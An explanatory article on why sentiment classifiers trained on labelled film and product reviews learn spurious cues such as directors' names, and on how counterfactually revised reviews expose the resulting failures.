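# Hidden failures of sentiment classifiers trained on labelled reviews

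## What does a review classifier learn, and what does its test score measure?

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels the opinion a text expresses, usually as positive or negative. Companies use these models on customer reviews to track satisfaction, and researchers have used the task since the early 2000s to compare language-processing methods. Developers usually train a model on labelled texts instead of writing rules by hand. They fit it to some of the texts (the training set) and measure how often it labels the rest correctly (the test set). The score often exceeds 90% on film, restaurant and product reviews.

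That score does not measure how the model arrives at its labels. The model can use any feature of a text that helps predict the label as a cue, such as the word "wonderful", a director's name, a rating typed into the last line, or the length of the review. A director's name may accompany praise in most of the collected reviews without itself being praise, and researchers call such a cue spurious. A classifier that relies on one can do well on the test set and still mislabel reviews from another year or another website. How this happens depends on where the labels come from and what training optimises.

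### From star ratings to labels

Reviews are a convenient source of labelled text because their writers have already attached a rating. One of the earliest machine-learning studies of sentiment classification was a 2002 paper on film reviews by Bo Pang, Lillian Lee and Shivakumar Vaithyanathan, according to skeptric's blog post *Thumbs Up?* (2023). Much of the later research uses a larger collection from IMDb, where users score films from 1 to 10 stars. Maas, Daly and colleagues assembled this collection of 50,000 reviews for *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). They labelled reviews with a score of 4 or less as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out the rest. The two labels are equally common, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Half of the reviews are used for training and half for testing.

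The label therefore comes from applying a threshold to the reviewer's score, and it can disagree with what the reviewer wrote. Leaving out middling scores also makes the task easier than classifying every review on the site, since lukewarm reviews are harder to classify than raves. A score of 90% on this test set doesn't measure how well a model handles lukewarm reviews.

The collection also has no more than 30 reviews of any film, and no film has reviews in both halves. The collection's README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, explains that the cap is there because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. Separating the films addresses a flaw that Maas and colleagues found in an older benchmark, a set of 2,000 film reviews that Pang and Lee released in 2004. In that set, 1,299 reviews shared their film with at least one other review. They covered 406 films, and for 249 of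 these, every review had the same label. When researchers split the set at random, as they commonly did, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A model could therefore gain accuracy by associating a character's name with a label, without using any words that express an opinion.

Three other collections recur in the research. SST-2 is the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of 11,855 sentences from film reviews, according to *Emotions are Subtle* (2021). SST-2's labels come from crowd workers instead of star ratings, according to bdp.glia.ca's *Socher et al. Recursive Deep Models*. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built the other two collections in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). Their Yelp polarity set has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of local businesses, and treats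 one or two stars as negative. Their Amazon polarity set has 3.6 million training and 400,000 test reviews of products. It omits three-star reviews because some are not obviously positive or negative, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015).

### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest kind is a linear model over word counts. It reduces a review to a list of how often each vocabulary word occurs, multiplies each count by a weight for that word, and adds up the results:

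score = bias + (weight of word 1 × its count) + (weight of word 2 × its count) + …

In the version called logistic regression, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the review is positive. A score of zero gives 50%, and the model labels the review positive when the probability is higher. The model ignores word order, so "wonderful, not dull" and "dull, not wonderful" get the same score. Even so, the method works well on reviews. Maas and colleagues reached about 88% on the IMDb test set with a linear support vector machine, which fits the weights by a slightly different criterion. Zhang and colleagues ran logistic regression on counts of the 50,000 most frequent words and got 92.2% right on Yelp and 90.4% on Amazon, so a model can score above 90% without being able to parse a sentence. When they also counted sequences of up to five words, which recovers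 some of the word order, the scores rose to 95.6% on Yelp and 92.0% on Amazon.

A second kind starts from a pretrained model such as BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. Pretraining teaches the network to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text, and in doing so it learns to represent each word in its context as a vector, a list of numbers. To make a classifier, developers attach a linear layer to the vector that represents the whole text and then adjust all the network's weights on labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses this method on IMDb and SST-2 and finds that performance usually peaks within one pass through the training data. Fine-tuning can also work with few labels. *Poodle* (Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl, 2025) drew 10,000 IMDb reviews at random and split them evenly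 into training and test sets. BERT classified 86% of the test reviews correctly after fine-tuning on 500 reviews and 90% after 5,000.

The third kind is a large language model. Developers give it a prompt that describes the labels and includes the review, then take the label from its reply. The prompt may include a few labelled examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). Either way, the model's weights don't change. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) prints one such prompt in full, for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The prompt describes the model as an expert analyst of film reviews and includes an excerpt and a label that an annotator has proposed. The model must reply with only "True" or "False". The prompt's wording and examples affect the score. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model got 91% of SST-2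 right with a basic prompt and 93% with a few examples, and a Gemini model went from 85% to 91%.

Whether fine-tuned or prompted models score higher depends on the language and the data. On English benchmarks, Valdes Gonzalez found that fine-tuned models were competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and often beat them. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) also ranks a fine-tuned model first for Turkish, but in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a Nepali benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on three-way sentiment in October 2026, but its lead over a fine-tuned model was within the statistical uncertainty. Both did far better than linear models trained on weighted word counts.

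Prompted models' scores on the older English datasets need particular care. Strassenburg and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-chat scored 93.7% on the test half of IMDb, but point out that the model may have seen the IMDb reviews in training. The dataset has been public since 2011, and the download includes the labels. If a model was trained on a review and its rating, its answer for that review is weak evidence of how it would classify a new one.

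### What training minimises

For linear and fine-tuned classifiers, training means choosing the weights that make the average loss on the labelled examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss on review 1 + … + loss on review n]

The usual loss on one review is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which applies to every word in the same way.

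Nothing in this quantity refers to meaning. For logistic regression one can check this directly by asking how the average loss changes with the weight of a single word. The slope is the average, over all training reviews, of

(count of the word in the review) × (predicted probability of positive − actual label),

where the actual label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Training lowers the weight when this average is above zero and raises it when the average is below. Two facts about a word enter the sum: which reviews contain it, and how far the predictions for those reviews are off. If someone exchanged "wonderful" and "Spielberg" throughout the training set, the two words would exchange weights and the loss would stay the same. The files that Maas and colleagues distribute make the point almost literally, because one version of the data replaces each word with an index number and a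 count. A linear model that learns from those files has no access to the words themselves.

Fine-tuning BERT has a different starting point, because pretraining has already given related words similar representations. But the loss on the labelled reviews has the same form, and it contains no term that favours adjectives over names.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted logistic regression to word counts from 10,662 sentences of film reviews and looked at the largest weights. The words that pushed the score towards positive included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg", the latter because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. The words that pushed it towards negative included "boring" and "failure", but also "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films.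 "Seagal" had a larger negative weight than "failure".

Suppose training gives "wonderful" a weight of +1.2, "Spielberg" +0.8 and "dull" −1.5, while "a" and "film" have no weight and the bias is zero. Logistic regression would learn the +0.8 for "Spielberg" if 69% of the training reviews that mentioned him once were positive and nothing else in them carried any weight, since log(0.69/0.31) is 0.8. Suppose also that "tedious" never occurred in the training set, so it adds nothing to the score.

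| Text | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| A wonderful Spielberg film | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 88% |
| A dull film | −1.5 | 18% |
| A dull Spielberg film | −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 | 33% |
| A tedious film | 0 | 50% |
| A tedious Spielberg film | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 69% |

The model correctly labels "A dull Spielberg film" as negative, although the name raises the probability of a positive label from 18% to 33%. The correct label hides the model's reliance on the name, because "dull" outweighs it. The model hasn't learned the word "tedious", so in "A tedious Spielberg film" nothing outweighs the name, and the model labels a complaint as praise. BERT would probably avoid this mistake because its pretraining covers both words, but the name can still change its prediction when a review's opinion is harder to read.

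### Why a random split hides the cue

The test set usually does not expose a weight like the one on "Spielberg", even though the model has not trained on those reviews, because developers split the collection at random. In a collection of 50,000 reviews, for example, 250 might mention Spielberg, 172 of them positive and 78 negative. A random division into halves puts about 125 of the 250 in each half, and about 86 of those 125 will be positive. Chance will seldom move that figure by more than seven or eight, so the name predicts a positive review about as well in the test half as in the training half. When a review mentions Spielberg and contains no other usable evidence, a model that answers "positive" will be right about 69% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss, so relying on the name raises the test score.

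The errors that the name causes have little effect on the test score. If the model mislabelled all 39 negative Spielberg reviews in the test half, its accuracy on the 25,000 reviews would fall by 0.16 percentage points. A larger test set would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the model's in-distribution accuracy, meaning its accuracy on reviews collected in the same way as the training reviews. In such reviews, the name is still associated with praise. Wang and Culotta give the example of Spielberg making a bad film. The new reviews contain his name but are mostly negative, so the weight that the model learned for the name now lowers its accuracy. A difference of this kind between the training data and later data is called distribution shift.

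Wang and Culotta also tested the effect of removing spurious words from the model. They sorted test sentences into a group where such words point to the correct label, as in praise that mentions Spielberg, and a group where they mislead, as in a complaint that mentions him. Then they removed words step by step, beginning with those most likely to be spurious. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. Performance on the misleading group improved by up to 20% on the film sentences and up to 30% on reviews of Kindle books. On the other group it fell by about 20%. Because that group was larger, the combined score on the film sentences gradually declined, so a developer who chose between these models by their overall score would have kept spurious words such as "Spielberg".

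Maas and colleagues put all reviews of a film in the same half of the data, which removes part of the problem. The name of a character who appears in only one film then can't help the classifier on test reviews, as it could if the pooled reviews were split at random. But a director's name still can, because reviews of different films by the same director can fall in different halves. Spielberg has directed dozens of films, and his name can predict praise in both the training and test reviews.

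## When is a cue in the text spurious?

Most people would call "Spielberg" a spurious cue and "wonderful" a genuine one, but the training loss does not distinguish between them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning theory offers no way to do so either. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a spurious cue, which classify ordinary words differently. Four cues show the differences: the name "Spielberg", the genre word "horror", the negation "not" and a typed rating such as "8/10".

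### Would changing the cue change the label?

Kaushik and colleagues take their definition from the study of causation. In most sciences, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, although changing the tide would not directly change the light.

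For a review, the equivalent question is whether changing the cue would change the correct label. "A dull Spielberg film" is still a complaint with another director's name in it. Replacing "horror" with "romantic" doesn't change the opinion either, but deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" turns a complaint into a recommendation. Under the causal definition, "Spielberg" and "horror" are therefore spurious and "not" is genuine. Whether "8/10" is spurious depends on the rest of the review. Changing it to "2/10" reverses the verdict of a review that says little else, but makes a long, enthusiastic review contradictory.

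To decide whether a word is spurious, Wang and Culotta ask whether it would be a determining factor in the label, all else being equal. In this test, only the text changes and the film stays the same, because a different director might have made a worse film, which the reviewer might have disliked. Two annotators applied the test to the words with the largest weights in the classifiers and agreed about 96% of the time. They judged 90 of 264 words from film reviews to be spurious, and 119 of 219 from Kindle reviews.

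Judging words from a list can still go wrong. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" had a large negative weight in a linear model trained on IMDb reviews and "romantic" a large positive one. They describe both words as seemingly irrelevant, along with "cannot". But changing "I cannot recommend it" to "I can recommend it" reverses the opinion, so "cannot" is a genuine cue in that sentence by their own definition.

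The definition also requires a decision about what the correct label is. Editing an IMDb review does not change the stars behind its label, so, taken literally, even "wonderful" has no effect on the label. In SST-2, crowd workers read each sentence before labelling it, so its words did influence the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that one can often describe the same task with the text as a cause of the label or the label as a cause of the text. Kaushik and colleagues allow for both by adding "or vice versa" to their definition. As an example of the label affecting the text, a reviewer who changed their mind about a film would delete "wonderful" but keep the director's name. The simplest way to apply the definition is to treat the label a careful reader would give the text as the correct one.

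Researchers seldom have two versions of a review that differ in a single word, so they usually have to infer a word's effect from the reviews they have. For each sentence that contained a given word, Wang and Culotta searched for the sentence with the most similar context but without that word, and compared the labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", and the labels differed, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of Kevin", and both sentences were positive, which suggests that "Spielberg" is spurious. Given one spurious and one genuine word from the film reviews, a model trained on the results of such comparisons ranked them correctly about 78% of the time. Some of its errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

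### Does a single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define spurious cues without mentioning causes. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label on its own. If the two labels are equally common, exactly half of the texts containing any given word are then positive. They argue that understanding language is such a task, so every correlation between a single word and the label is an artefact of how people produced or collected the data. By this definition, all four cues are spurious wherever they occur more often with one label than the other, and so is the word "wonderful".

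This definition has the advantage that anyone with the data can check it by counting. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of reviews that contain the word, p is the share of them that are positive, and p0 is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 0.5 for balanced data. The statistic z is the distance between p and p0 in standard errors. If a word occurs in 400 reviews and 60% of them are positive, z is 0.1/0.025 = 4. If it occurs in only 40 reviews and the share is the same, z is about 1.3, which often happens by chance. For the 250 imagined Spielberg reviews, 172 of them positive, z is 5.9.

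A researcher who tests every word in a vocabulary needs a strict threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01 and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides that level by the number of tests. This gave a threshold z of about 5. A threshold of 4 would be too low, because about one in 28,000 words with no real connection to the label would reach it by luck.

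A frequent word needs only a small imbalance to pass. At a threshold of 5, a word in 100 reviews needs a positive share of 75%, while a word in 10,000 reviews needs only 52.5%. Gardner and colleagues tested the SNLI dataset, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words most strongly tied to the "neither" label were "for" and "to". Earlier studies had ranked words by share alone, which gives little weight to common words with a slight imbalance.

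Gardner and colleagues also found signs that models learn these imbalances. They gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

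To explain where the imbalances come from, they imagine a person who draws examples from a balanced pool and rejects a fraction r of the negative ones that contain a certain word. The positive share among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r), or 60% if the person rejects a third. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change the share, but z grows with the square root of n, so a larger dataset will have more words above the threshold.

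### Informative words and necessary words

Eisenstein tested this definition against the causal one with an artificial language. Each sentence has a subject such as "the pizza", then "was" or "was not", then an adjective. If 70% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 70% of those about sushi are negative, a classifier can gain accuracy from the word "pizza", although replacing it with "sushi" never changes the opinion.

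A word can also be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it changes the correct label. Suppose half of the positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and half "was not disappointing", while half of the negative ones have the form "was disappointing" and half "was not delicious". "Not", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur equally often with both labels, so all have a z of zero. Yet deleting "not" or swapping one adjective for the other reverses the opinion. A cue's informativeness (how much it helps a classifier predict the label) is therefore separate from the label's invariance (whether the correct label stays the same when the cue changes).

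Eisenstein is most concerned about cues, such as "Spielberg" and "horror", that predict the label even though the label doesn't depend on them. These correlations are more likely to change from one dataset to the next. For example, it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" to mean "bad". A z-statistic cannot distinguish these cues from ones the label does depend on, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the language and the task.

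Eisenstein's distinction still puts "not" in the same group as "delicious". Most people see a difference, because "not" expresses no opinion until it combines with another word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, capture this with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** take a text that contains the cue and has the label, and replace the cue with something else that fits the context. How likely is the label to change?
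- **Probability of sufficiency:** take a text that lacks the cue and has a different label, and add the cue. How likely is the text to acquire the label?

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity, since removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but low on sufficiency, since adding it to a text does not reliably make the text negative. "The movie is brilliant" scores high on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes "not" spurious even though readers need it to understand a sentence. They concede that the definition, strictly applied, may make every cue spurious, because some context can always change a word's effect. In practice they would accept a cue as genuine if its sufficiency is high.

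Both probabilities depend on the surrounding text. Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the opinion does depend on the film title. The probabilities also depend on the text's length, since deleting one "not" from a review of several hundred words will seldom change the review's label.

Joshi and colleagues discuss directors' names and negation. The table extends their two measures to "horror" and "8/10".

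| Cue | Does changing it change the correct label? | Does it predict the label in ordinary data? | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | No | Yes | Low | Low |
| "horror" | No | Yes | Low | Low |
| "not" | Often, in a short text | Often | High in a short text | Low |
| "8/10" | Mainly if the review says little else | Yes | Low in most reviews | High |

"Spielberg" and "not" require different tests. A tester can replace "Spielberg" with another name and check that the classifier's prediction stays the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a model counterfactually invariant if it passes every such swap. This test is wrong for "not", because changing that word should change the prediction. The tester instead has to compare texts that all contain "not" but have different labels, and those texts will also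 differ in other words.

That makes the result harder to interpret, as Joshi and colleagues show with a task like SNLI. They tested sentence pairs that share most of their words, but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large got 56% right on a test set built for the purpose and 94% on similar pairs from the collection it had trained on. The purpose-built set uses constructions that are rare in the training data, so the low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

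### How the correlations arise

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, build on the causal diagrams of Veitch and colleagues to distinguish three processes that can connect a cue to a label. They needed the distinction to evaluate invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to discard cues whose predictive value varies between data sources.

**The label generates the cue.** A reviewer may type "8/10" because they like a film, or a website may add the word "Recommended" to the text of every favourable review. Under Kaushik and colleagues' "or vice versa" clause, neither cue is spurious, because changing the opinion would change the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues still treat such cues as shortcuts, because their link to the label can disappear or reverse elsewhere. For example, a model that relies on "Recommended" would lose its cue if the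 website stopped adding the word.

**A hidden common cause influences both the cue and the label.** Veitch and colleagues suggest that fans of romantic comedies may score all films higher than horror fans do. A reviewer's taste then affects both the genre they review and the score they give, so "horror" becomes a sign of a negative review even if horror films are no worse. The name "Spielberg" fits the same pattern if we treat the film as the common cause, because a film he directed leads reviewers to mention his name and often to praise the film.

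**The selection of the sample depends on both the cue and the label.** Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Suppose each genre has 100 films, half of them good. If 40 good and 5 bad horror films pass the cut, along with 45 good and 40 bad romantic comedies, then 89% of the horror films in the dataset are good, against 53% of the romantic comedies. "Horror" is therefore a sign of praise in the dataset, although the genres were equally good before the selection.

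"Horror" can point towards either label, depending on how people wrote and collected the reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues note that selection, unlike the other two processes, operates only when someone decides which reviews to include. In the example, adding the films with fewer than 100 reviews would remove the correlation, but adding more reviews by the same horror fans would not remove a correlation that comes from their taste. Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who rejects examples, which is also a form of selection. Eisenstein objects that their account focuses too narrowly on annotators' biases. An imbalance can arise just because reviewers happen to like pizza.

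### Should "amazing" count as a spurious cue?

"Amazing" correlates with positive labels because it expresses a positive opinion, but Gardner and colleagues still count it as spurious. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often people use "amazing" in favourable reviews and is not evidence that a machine understands the reviews. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use the word, but they object to a test of understanding that a model can pass by counting such words.

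One difficulty with this argument is that it also applies to combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But a model can memorise the four word pairs, and it will then probably label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, one would have to balance pairs as well, for instance by including each phrase with the opposite label, but then the model would have nothing to learn. In general, a dataset that balances every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no usable information about the label.

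Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balance is desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as the assumption that a person who receives a gift is pleased. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but a reader without it would understand less. Similarly, someone who can read only the word "amazing" in a review has good reason to guess that the rest is favourable. Joshi and colleagues add that a model's output should depend on words that the label depends on. They see a problem only when the model ignores the other words that matter, for example by labelling every text that contains "not" as negative.

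Gardner and colleagues have some evidence that balance helps. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on a particular subset of SNLI did better on new kinds of data. When Gardner and colleagues ran their test on this subset, far fewer words exceeded the threshold than in a random sample of the same size. But the subset consists of examples that are ambiguous to models, so it may have helped for reasons other than balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot remove all harmful correlations without destroying useful information, though they do not dispute that it can remove some.

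For sentiment classifiers, these objections seem decisive against defining a spurious cue by imbalance. That definition would treat "amazing" and "Spielberg" alike, although a model would perform worse if it ignored "amazing" and be safer if it ignored "Spielberg". The z-statistic is still useful for finding candidates. Eisenstein argues that a cue which is spurious in the causal sense must also be informative, so a developer can start with the words that have a high z-statistic and then check which of them the opinion depends on.

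### The typed rating

A rating such as "8/10" passes most of these tests. The reviewer wrote it to summarise their own opinion, and it may be clearer than the prose because, as Pang and Lee (2005) point out in *Seeing stars*, high praise from an understated author can seem lukewarm. The rating is almost the opposite of "not" in its necessity and sufficiency. A reader doesn't need it in an enthusiastic review, but it is enough to determine the label of a review that says little else. By Joshi and colleagues' measure, it is one of the least spurious cues a review can contain.

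Researchers have long treated a rating written in a review as giving away the label. In 2002, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan automatically extracted reviewers' ratings and converted them into labels. If such a rating is left in the text, a classifier only has to repeat the conversion. For *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee removed explicit ratings from the reviews they used. Kaushik and colleagues kept the ratings when they paid people to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews, and one editor changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", treating the rating as part of the opinion. According to *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), a classifier trained on IMDb may ignore the rest of a review that contains a score.

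Ratings also transfer badly between sources. Three stars is a good score on a four-star scale and a poor one on a ten-star scale, and many texts that express opinions contain no score. Even in a film review, "8/10" may be someone else's verdict, as in "I can't see why critics gave this 8/10".

Whether the cue is acceptable therefore depends on what the classifier is for, and Veitch and colleagues say the same of spurious correlations in general. A company that wants to know how satisfied its reviewers are has no reason to ignore a score they typed in their reviews. A test of whether a model can read opinions must exclude the score, because a correct answer based on it doesn't show that the model can read them.

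A developer who plans to use the classifier on texts without scores has another reason to remove scores from the training reviews: even an accurate score can reduce how much the model learns from the words around it. Suppose a positive review contains both "masterpiece" and "8/10", and the model is a logistic regression, which adjusts its weights in proportion to the prediction error. If the model gives the review a 0.5 probability of being positive, the error is 0.5. Once the weight of "8/10" has grown enough to raise that probability to 0.98, the error is 0.02, and the review increases the weight of "masterpiece" by only a twenty-fifth as much.

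## What happens when a review is edited to reverse its sentiment?

A researcher can test whether a classifier treats "horror" as a sign of a negative review by reversing the opinion in each review and leaving everything else alone. "Horror" then appears in a favourable review, and a classifier that relies on the word will make more mistakes. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues published a set of reversed IMDb reviews and compared how five kinds of classifier labelled the original and reversed versions.

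### Rewriting the reviews

Researchers excluded the longest 20% of reviews in the training half of the IMDb dataset, then drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them positive. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rewrote each review so that the opposite label applied. They were asked to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They earned $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes in pilot studies.

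Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They accepted neither version for 60 reviews. For the others, they kept one accepted version at random, which left 2,440 pairs: 1,707 for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing.

Some workers replaced the words that expressed the opinion, so that a "thoroughly captivating" thriller became "thoroughly mind numbing". Others kept the positive words but changed what the sentence meant. One turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and added "who are they kidding?"

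The two workers often edited different parts of the same review. On average, both changed 25.5% of the positions that either of them changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest ones. There is usually more than one way to reverse a review's sentiment, so some of the words a worker left alone can still express an opinion.

### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

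The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on the original and the revised test reviews, in that order. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes are linear models over weighted word counts. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight directly from how often it occurs with each label. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes the word sequence in both directions, and it was not pretrained here.

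| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
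| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the SVM correctly labelled 80% of the original test reviews but only 51% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. The Bi-LSTM did only slightly better on the revised reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, or about 25 of the 488 reviews. With so few test reviews, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three to four points, so the SVM's drop is far too large to be chance, but BERT's is less certain.

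Training on eleven times as many original reviews improved most of the scores but hardly narrowed the gap between original and revised reviews. The SVM trained on 19,000 originals scored 87.8% on original reviews but only 60.9% on revised ones. BERT scored 88.3% on revised reviews, about five points below its score on originals. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's score drops less because it was pretrained on a larger and more varied body of text, where the spurious patterns in film reviews may not have held.

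A classifier that responds to the opinion in a review should label both the original and the revised version correctly. The SVM trained on 1,700 original reviews mislabelled 20% of the originals and 49% of the revised versions, so it got both right in at least 31% and at most 51% of pairs. For BERT, the limits are about 70% and 82%.

### Which words misled the classifiers?

The linear models' weights are evidence that the models relied on spurious cues. The words that pushed strongly towards a positive label included "romantic", "lives", "life", "works" and "my", while those that pushed towards a negative one included "horror", "script", "minutes", "effort" and "jesus". If a worker turns a complaint about a horror film's script into praise, "horror" and "script" usually remain and still lower the score.

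Kaushik and colleagues also tried to measure how well the unedited words predict a review's sentiment. They took the original training reviews, deleted the passages that workers had changed, trained new models on what was left, and tested them on complete original reviews. The SVM got 57.8% right, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the leftover text carries some information about the label, even though it also fits a review with the opposite opinion. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

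The leftover words predict the label with accuracy near 60%, which seems too low to explain the SVM's whole fall from 80% to 51%. The edits must also have moved the SVM's score less than the words they replaced did.

One likely reason accuracy falls on revised reviews is that some edits reverse praise without removing it. A model that adds up word weights gives "fantastic" the same positive weight in "is supposed to be fantastic" as in "is fantastic". It mislabels the revised sentence because it cannot represent how the words combine. Since "fantastic" is a genuine cue under the causal definition, the fall in accuracy reflects both reliance on spurious cues and a failure to account for the context of genuine ones.

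### Did the editors' own vocabulary matter?

The revised reviews may also contain words that film reviewers use less often. If so, a classifier could fail on them because the wording is unfamiliar, whether or not it relies on the word "horror".

The models trained on revised reviews failed on the originals, where the SVM scored 58.3% and naive Bayes 50.9%. This result fits two explanations. In the revised training set, the unedited parts of originally negative reviews carry a positive label, so a model could learn that "horror" is a sign of praise and then misclassify ordinary reviews. But a model that had learned only the words the workers favoured when editing would also misclassify them.

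Two other results point more clearly to the workers' vocabulary. The SVM scored 91.2% when trained and tested on revised reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. The revised reviews were evidently easier to classify, as we would expect if workers used a smaller range of opinion words than reviewers do. The words workers inserted most often to make a review positive included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

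Kaushik and colleagues also trained models to distinguish original reviews from revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, naive Bayes 69.2% and the SVM 67.4%. BERT might have detected contradictions between the edited and unedited parts of a review. Naive Bayes and the SVM used only word counts, so their scores show that the two sets differ in their words.

Unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the only cause, though. A model that ignored the new words and had no other evidence would score about 50% on revised reviews. After training on 19,000 originals, Naive Bayes scored 42.8% on 488 revised reviews, a shortfall that is unlikely to be due to chance. The unedited text must have led it to predict the old label for many of them.

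The experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed. Measuring this would have required some workers to rewrite reviews without changing the sentiment. If accuracy had also fallen on those reviews, the rewriting itself would have caused that part of the drop.

### Training on both versions

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on both versions of each review. A word that the workers left unchanged, such as "horror", appears in both the negative and the positive version, so it no longer predicts the label, while "captivating" and "mind numbing" still do. In the SVM trained on both versions, "horror", "romantic" and the other seemingly irrelevant words no longer served as predictors.

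The paper attributes this to workers never having edited the words on its list of irrelevant words, but in its own counts, "even", which is on that list, is among the words workers most often inserted and removed. "Even" strengthens the complaint in "I didn't even finish it", so it probably doesn't belong on the list.

The fairest comparison is between training on 3,400 original reviews and training on 1,700 originals plus 1,700 revised reviews, because the amount of text is the same. Switching to the mixed set raised the SVM's accuracy on revised reviews from 54.3% to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy on originals by 1.4 points. BERT's accuracy rose 9 points on revised reviews and fell 1.7 points on originals. Some of the gain must come from learning the workers' style, since the same pool of workers wrote the revised reviews used for training and testing.

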